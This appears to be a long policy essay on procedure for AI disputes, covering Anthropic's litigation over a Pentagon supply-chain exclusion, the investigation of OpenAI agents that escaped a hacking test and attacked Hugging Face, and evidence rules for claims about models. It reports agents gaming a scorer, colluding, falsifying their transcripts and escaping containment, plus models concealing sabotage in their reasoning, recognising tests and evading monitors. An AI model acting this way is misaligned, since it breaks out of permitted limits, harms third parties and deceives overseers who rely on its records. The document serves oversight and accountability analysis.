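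In September the majority avoided much of that question by finding that any mistake had been harmless. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his mind. The court reasoned that Anthropic couldn't show an earlier chance to respond would have helped, since it had now made its case and lost. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.

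The argument from harmlessness is not very convincing. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before anyone wrote the memo supporting it. A refusal to reverse it three months later, during a lawsuit, is weak evidence of what he would have decided if he had had the facts at the start. Lin rejected a similar argument for this reason.

Under the Act, the official who makes the accusation also reads the response, so an earlier hearing would have gone to Hegseth as well. If he was determined to exclude Anthropic, two weeks' notice in February would have changed nothing. This is a decent objection to the case for an earlier hearing, but it is mainly a reason to have somebody else decide.

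The two courts also weighed the stakes differently. Lin thought the government's actions threatened to cripple a company and discourage public debate. The D.C. Circuit's April order described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order weighed this risk against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. A judge who weighs the stakes this way will probably find after-the-fact review sufficient in almost any wartime case.

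Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the Act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic, however, had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

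Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. Anthropic therefore remains subject to only one of the two designations.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

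### What a hearing could have tested

Neither court held a trial with witnesses. In California, both sides agreed that Lin could decide on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July or August argument for the legal publication Lawfare. The table sets out the Department's main concerns and how a hearing might have dealt with them.

| The Department's concern | What came out in court | What a hearing could have tested |
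|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation | Anthropic said it had no such access, and the government stopped relying on the claim | Engineers for both sides could inspect an installed copy |
| A new version might contain hidden faults | The Department and its cloud providers test each version before use | Testers could try to find faults that someone had planted |
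| Anthropic wanted to approve military operations | Michael traced this to a proposal that the Department phone Anthropic for exceptions to its red lines | The people at the December 2025 meeting could say what was proposed |
| An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use | The executive and the contractor could testify in private |
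| The Department could not trust Anthropic | The Department cited the contract dispute and Anthropic's public statements | Very little, because this is mostly a judgement |

The second concern matters most, because the D.C. Circuit's decision depends heavily on it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a fault, while Katsas thought the model's unpredictability was reason enough for concern. An experiment could have given them evidence of how well the tests work. Anthropic could train 20 copies of Claude, ten with a hidden tendency to refuse certain military tasks, and the Department's testers could try to identify those ten. The fear of a secretly altered update would look much weaker if they found all ten, but if they found only four, Hegseth would have a good argument for exclusion that he didn't have in March.

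Such a trial would be less informative about open refusals. If Anthropic tells the Department that the next version won't select targets, there is nothing hidden to detect. The Department, rather than an adjudicator, should then decide whether to buy it.

The incident over the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, should have been easier to settle. Bot Mutiny recounts from the opinion that press reports, which Anthropic itself put into the record, said the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding. The public file in California didn't establish whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality or about Claude's ability to do the job, though a few hours of questioning would probably have done so. A worry about legality might suggest that Anthropic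 would interfere in future, but a customer should want a supplier to raise doubts about whether its product can do the job.

### Secrecy and speed

Secrecy is a poor reason for refusing Anthropic a hearing in this case, even though some evidence about a military AI system has to stay secret. The government put its whole file under section 3252 on the court's public docket. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Department had granted after 18 months of vetting. Clearance doesn't entitle a company to see everything, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody there could safely hear the accusation.

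When evidence really is classified, the government can disclose the unclassified part and let the judge read the rest alone. The judge then hears only the government's account of the classified part, so a mistake in it may go uncorrected. Lawyers with security clearance can reduce that problem by reading the classified evidence and challenging it on the company's behalf.

Lawyers with security clearances would have trouble with technical evidence, though. If a classified report claimed that Claude contained a back door, a lawyer who couldn't discuss it with Anthropic's engineers might not notice that the mechanism was impossible. The adjudicator would need to clear at least one engineer, or release a summary of the mechanism that left out how the government had learned of it. Michael's memo didn't describe any mechanism, and an advocate could have objected to that omission without seeing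 any classified information.

Speed is a better argument for acting before a hearing. A department that believes a supplier might sabotage its next update shouldn't have to install that update while it waits. But it could refuse new versions for a few weeks and keep using the one it had already tested. That would have dealt with the risk that the government eventually relied on. The D.C. Circuit was right that the military can't use models "trapped in amber" forever, but a three-week pause is much easier to tolerate.

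Courts can also move quickly. Lin issued her temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, after receiving written arguments from both sides and holding a hearing. The Department, which already knew the facts, took 76 days to answer Anthropic's objections after sending its supporting material. But the D.C. Circuit didn't rule until September 25, about three weeks after the Department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude. By then, a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal.

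Review after the fact therefore needs deadlines, as in California's procedure for suspended truck operators. The government should also have to hand over its unclassified reasons within two or three days of an exclusion. If the government misses a deadline without good reason, the exclusion should lapse.

An order that withdraws a model from everyone, like the one in June, needs at least as much care. The supply chain exclusion mainly hurt Anthropic and its military customers, but a general withdrawal also affects hospitals, software companies and others who have no part in the dispute. These users should be able to tell the adjudicator what they would lose, and officials should consider whether blocking one dangerous use would be enough. Some dangers would still justify withdrawing a model immediately, such as attackers using it to break into power stations.

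## The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents running on two of those models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

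Two reports on the incident came out on August 26. OpenAI wrote one, and two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the other. Nobody had the job of arguing against OpenAI in either investigation, and no neutral panel ruled on what the company had done wrong.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI's report covers events from the first warning signs in the spring to the clean-up in late July. The company hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers and check key findings. Experts hired this way often work under legal privilege, so the public may never learn what they advised.

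The second report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had a much narrower subject. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the incident. The request was reasonable because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, but this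 question was also the most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI.

The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. In a summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) confirms that the agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. An advocate for Hugging Face would probably have started with these questions.

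The investigators couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. It withheld some details of the model's training and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says otherwise.

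OpenAI read several drafts by the outside investigators and commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. In a court, both sides would have disclosed material to each other, and each could have challenged the other's account before anyone relied on it.

### What each report found

OpenAI's report is the better source on the missed warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and added protections, and the tests resumed on July 7. The break-in at Hugging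 Face began four days later.

These facts are embarrassing, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. But neither its report nor the outside investigators' report answers what is probably the most important question about the people involved: why a problem that one team saw in May was, in OpenAI's words, "not apparent to leaders" handling the incident in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such warnings. The outside investigators couldn't pursue the question because OpenAI's response was out of scope.

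OpenAI also looked for causes in training and found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch. Both behaviors increased as training went on. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

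The METR and Redwood report explains much better what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, but METR found that within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the required answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

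The evidence for this motive is decent but not conclusive. METR had AI analysts sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives overlapped heavily, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. OpenAI's description may therefore be incomplete rather than wrong. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them and are trying to disguise how they got them.

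Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR didn't publish the full prompt either, but in its outside report it said the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another route.

### How the investigators got more data

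OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators ended that visit with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and no good way to tell what was missing. They asked for a fuller set, but offered to publish with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted this offer at first, saying the full set would take much longer to put together.

On the second visit, the investigators tried to find the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a nearly complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

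The third visit changed the report a great deal. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records, which a report based on the original two days would have missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had directed much of the cheating.

OpenAI may have provided information partly because the published report would otherwise have had a large stated gap. Milgrom and Roberts similarly argue that a party discloses when silence would look worse. But OpenAI could have refused, and the investigators had no power to compel it.

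### Falsified records

A transcript is the main record of what an agent did. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, agents had falsified that record, for example by making it show the output of a command that never ran. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. More ambitious forgeries would be harder to find, so METR couldn't rule out having missed some.

OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors used a separate set of logs, or if OpenAI meant a narrower kind of manipulation, but readers can't tell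 which. Someone with both reports could probably have settled the matter quickly by questioning OpenAI's engineers, and this is the best argument for cross-examination to come out of the incident.

Other records were missing. System resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. As a check, its AI analysts took 100 surviving messages and found the exact step that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

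That is a good result, but a sample of surviving messages can't reveal any that were deleted. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought deletion was unlikely because it had seen agents try to delete messages but had never seen one succeed. An earlier copy, stored where no agent could reach it, would have removed most of the doubt.

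The investigators also had to rely on analysis of questionable reliability. Nobody could read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action.

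METR noticed no outright lies, but wasn't confident that it would have caught any. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's premises, could have repeated a sample of the analysis without sending any data to a competitor. That model might have been less capable, but it would have made different mistakes.

### The critics

On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, objecting that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation and limited its data to one week (Blumenthal, 2026). He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. Blumenthal asked for a list of every site the agents had used and called for mandatory independent audits.

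METR's findings could still be correct despite the German posts, because METR claimed only to have most of the communication related to one attack during one week. But the posts show that readers could learn little from the findings, since METR's answer was careful but the question was narrow.

Senator Josh Hawley also planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in The Guardian that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a more permanent arrangement, a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The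 body would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and would protect some confidential information.

The critics made mistakes too. Blumenthal wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. In METR's account, the agents that used this word were risking their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Common Dreams described the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human staff, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool automated checks and only rarely seemed to be trying to fool people. An opponent who lacks access to the evidence can easily mislead an adjudicator, even when arguing in good faith.

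METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. It acknowledged that this concern had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR's openness is admirable, but readers can't tell which passages would have been more critical without that concern.

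### The Safety Board's party system

Arnold and Llerena take the National Transportation Safety Board as their model. The Board is an independent US federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, and operators must preserve wreckage and records. Its procedure is inquisitorial, and its rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties.

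The Board can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it uses outside experts through its party system. After a crash, the investigator in charge invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Each sends technical specialists, who examine the wreckage and records in groups led by the Board's staff. The parties may propose findings at the end, but the staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on the probable cause.

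Claimants, insurers and their representatives can't be parties to the Board's investigation, and the organisations taking part can't be represented by lawyers. Federal law also bars the Board's report from lawsuits for damages. Courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected, and each side can hire its own experts to interpret them. The argument over who should pay therefore takes place in court, under adversarial rules.

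The parties often disagree, and the Board benefits when they do. After USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pushed the wrong rudder pedal, while the airline and the pilots' union blamed the rudder. The Board concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. Both explanations had well-informed supporters, but the Board controlled the investigation and wrote the conclusion.

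It can also discipline a company that publishes its own account first. In April 2018 the Board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details and blamed the driver. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. In its final report in 2020, the Board blamed both Tesla's Autopilot software, which had steered the car towards a barrier, and the driver, who was distracted.

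| | OpenAI's own investigation | METR and Redwood | The Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The Board |
| Access to evidence | Its own systems and staff | What OpenAI agreed to supply | Subpoenas |
| Company's part in the report | Writes it | Comments on drafts and redacts | Supplies experts and proposes findings |
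| Special bar on use in damages suits | No | No | Yes |

If a similar board had investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised internal software could all have been parties. Hugging Face could have compared OpenAI's account with its own logs. The board's staff could have asked who knew about the message board in May, and extended the dates once the answer turned out to matter.

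The claim that incident inquiries should be adversarial looks too strong on this comparison. Most of the gaps in August arose because OpenAI controlled the scope and the evidence. An investigator with legal powers could have fixed that without anyone arguing for either side. Without those powers, an advocate would have had the same trouble as METR and would probably have been less welcome.

The party system creates a conflict of interest that would be worse for AI. Manufacturers usually expect lawsuits after a crash, so their experts have a reason to steer the investigation. In 2000 the research organisation RAND warned the Board about this and urged it to use more outside experts. Independent engineers who understand an aircraft are fairly easy to find, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used its research model. A board for AI would need its own technical staff and computing budget, since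 the speed of METR's analysis depended on limits that OpenAI set and later raised.

### Blame and candour

One argument for keeping blame out of an investigation is that witnesses will say more. Suppose an on-call engineer advised colleagues on June 27 that the test could continue. An investigator wants to know what the engineer saw on the screen and why it looked harmless. If the answer could lose the company a lawsuit and the engineer a job, a lawyer will recommend saying as little as possible.

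The same fear discourages people from reporting near-misses, which are easy to keep quiet because nobody was hurt. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect near-misses as well as accidents, so analysts can study single cases and look for patterns across many. The June 27 alert would have made a very useful near-miss report.

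The reply is that a company with no opponent controls the account of what happened. OpenAI decided which weeks outsiders could examine and published its own report the same day as theirs. Its report also contains several reassuring claims that no outsider had a mandate to test. For example, OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The first claim rests on what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, and the second on hindsight about a known attack. Both may well be true, and METR thought it likely that filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

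Platformer could also point out that OpenAI didn't have to make this much detail public. Voluntary disclosure produced two long reports within six weeks, including facts that hurt the company. A threat of blame might have produced less detail, but it might equally have produced an answer about May.

The Safety Board's rules suggest a way to get most of both benefits. The law could keep engineers' statements and the investigators' analysis out of damages suits, because people need to be candid about what they remember and think. The threat of a suit doesn't change what logs have recorded, but people can delete them, so courts and regulators should be able to obtain logs and punish their destruction. If the parties still disagree about who was responsible or what OpenAI must change, they can argue it before an adjudicator after the neutral investigation ends. Sheppard and Vidmar found that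 witnesses slant their testimony after talking to an advocate, which is another reason to hold the neutral investigation first.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the leading developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

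Such an investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in a slightly different situation. It would then look for the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would deal with it. For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
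- read complete transcripts;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

METR would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be the most direct test of a cause, but also the most expensive.

METR got nearly complete transcripts on the third visit and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it couldn't run the main model or investigate its training. OpenAI was therefore the only source on why its model had behaved this way, and nobody could check its explanation.

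METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Its proposal is inquisitorial, with no opponent. That seems right for finding causes, where the main difficulty is getting access to models and data. An opponent would be more useful at the end, when the company claims its fix works and wants to restart.

### Reporting deadlines

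State laws set deadlines for a first report, which is a much smaller task. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

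The date from which a deadline is counted matters more than its length. The table counts both limits from three dates in OpenAI's account, as if both laws had been in force and covered the events. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13.

| If the clock started with | 72 hours would end on | 15 days would end on |
|---|---|---|
| The first security alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| The discovery of administrator access, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
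| The link to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

A 72-hour reporting limit running from either early alert would have required a report before the attack. A 15-day limit would have expired during the attack or a week after it, depending on which alert started the clock. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, which was within both limits if the clock started on July 20.

California's law probably would not have covered the early alerts. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion applies. A broader duty to report near-misses would avoid this dispute,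 though the state would need enough staff to read the reports.

A report to the state wouldn't have stopped the test in any case. OpenAI has since changed its internal rule so that responders to a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The test continued on June 27 because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule the same uncertainty would be a reason to stop it.

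## Rules of evidence and burdens of proof for claims about a model

OpenAI's 30-minute rule settles what happens when nobody can tell whether an alert is real. A panel ruling on a release or a rollback needs similar rules for other claims about a model, including which test results, transcripts and logs it can rely on and how sure it must be before it acts. US federal courts have drafted, but not adopted, a rule on machine evidence that deals with part of this.

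### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts already screen expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

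Judges apply these conditions using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. The judge can hold a hearing on these questions without the jury.

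A party may offer a machine's output without an expert witness. Suppose a police technician runs a photo through a face-recognition program and prints out a match. The technician can testify to running the program but knows nothing about its error rate. Under draft Rule 707, a court could admit such output only if it met the four conditions of Rule 702. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers.

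The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) contains the draft and its explanatory note. Under the note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. If nobody can explain how a machine-learning system reached its answer, the court should usually exclude the answer unless validation studies show a low error rate.

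Of the 59 public comments in the agenda book, three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor, strongly favoured it because parties often try to introduce technical evidence through the wrong witness. Lawyers for Civil Justice found the draft too permissive and wanted courts, by default, to admit machine opinions only through an expert. The federal magistrate judges' association preferred to wait and see which problems arise. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence.

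Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee supervising the drafters sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026. The drafters planned a small conference for the autumn, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule was still a draft in early December 2026.

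The Justice Department's objection has some force in court, but Rule 702 doesn't apply to a company's release panel. The draft covers only output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, such as an AI monitor's verdict that a transcript is harmless. It would not cover a plain record of a model deleting files, but a panel can still ask the four questions about both kinds of output.

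### Benchmark and red-team results

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and *red-teaming* means attacking a model to make it misbehave. A model can do well on either for the wrong reason. An article in the agenda book describes an image classifier that learned to tell huskies from wolves by whether the picture had snow in it. A coding model could likewise pass a file-deletion test because the test was in its training data, and later delete a customer's files.

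The developer should show that it tested the version customers will get, with the same tools and instructions. It should report how many runs it did, how it scored them and how often the scoring is wrong. For red-teaming, the panel also needs to know how much time and what access the attackers had, since an afternoon without a successful attack is weak evidence of safety.

A harder problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

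A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it, or believe it and behave no differently, so the 96% alone does not show that awareness of a test changed the model's behavior. Other measurements give lower figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the share rose in some of the most worrying scenarios, such as resistance to shutdown.

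The 96% also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work. If the model has the same suspicion in 90% of real tasks, the suspicion hardly distinguishes tests from work (0.96 / 0.90 = 1.07), and a badly behaved model couldn't use it to decide when to behave. If the rate in real tasks is only 5%, the ratio is 19, and such a model could use the suspicion to behave well mainly during tests, so good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models could tell tests from real work, so a panel could reasonably ask for this comparison.

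An opponent can make a good argument about sample size. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs with no misbehaviour. If all the runs count, the panel can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. If the panel counts only the 4% of runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't raise the possibility of a test, 40 runs remain and that upper limit rises to about 7%.

The panel most needs to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates this. Anthropic did try to measure it in Mythos Preview. According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, the model became slightly but consistently more willing to help with misuse when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness of testing. Before accepting a clean score as proof of safety,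 a panel should require an experiment like this, or pairs of tasks that differ only in the clues that reveal a test. Some doubt would remain because, as UK AISI acknowledges, a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Bad test results need less support than good ones. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer shouldn't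 be able to dismiss a failure merely by showing that the model suspected a test, though it could still argue that the scenario was absurd.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is becoming riskier for a panel to treat that text as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

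GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports. A model that can solve such problems without written working may leave the important step out of its reasoning. Recent models are also better at omitting particular content on request, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figure for how often models omit content without being asked.

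Written reasoning can still be strong evidence against a model. In another set of tests, UK AISI examined cases in which models continued sabotage they had already reasoned about. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. Anyone who read only the output shown to users would have been misled.

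A panel should therefore give a damaging passage much more weight than a reassuring one, as courts often do with a person's admissions and denials. Before relying on a reassuring passage, it should have:

- the raw text instead of a summary;
- an account of whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there, which METR also asked Anthropic about;
- a measure of how hard a task the model can do without writing anything;
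- a comparison of the reasoning with what the model actually did.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators of how far people can still rely on a model's written reasoning. A panel could then start from those figures.

### Activity logs

Before a court considers what a record proves, someone has to *authenticate* it by showing that it is what they claim it is, which takes little evidence. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can replace a witness for many computer records. According to the draft's note, authentication doesn't establish reliability. A log can be genuine and still contain false entries, like the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident.

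Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on the draft, suggested asking for tamper-evident records, the model version and setting that produced them, and an independent check that nothing is missing. One common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody edits an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change, so comparing the last fingerprint with a copy stored elsewhere will expose the edit.

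Fingerprints can't stop an agent from writing a false entry, so the logging software also has to run where the agent can't reach it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends treating all AI output as untrusted and protecting the recording systems as security-critical.

The rules committee has also drafted, but not approved, a rule on deepfakes. The draft would require the challenger to first produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is fake. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. That seems fair when both sides can examine the item, but an AI developer usually runs the logging system, and an outsider may be unable to find any evidence of tampering. So the developer should have to prove the integrity of its own logs from the start.

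Companies also use AI to search logs too long for people to read, and the results are machine opinions of the kind Rule 707 addresses. After Claude models reached the open internet during four hacking tests, Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Planting 100 fake incidents in the logs would give a much better estimate of how often the search misses incidents.

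The absence of an alert is weak evidence too. 凤凰网 reports that in UK AISI's least protected simulated environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for customers would probably be lower.

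### Staff testimony

An engineer might testify that an alert arrived at two o'clock and that she told colleagues to carry on. The panel needs to know only whether she was there and remembers it well. If she testifies that the model is too weak to replace a junior researcher, she is giving an opinion, and the panel should also ask what supports it. The official notes to Rule 702 require experts who rely on experience to explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is sufficient and how they applied it to the facts.

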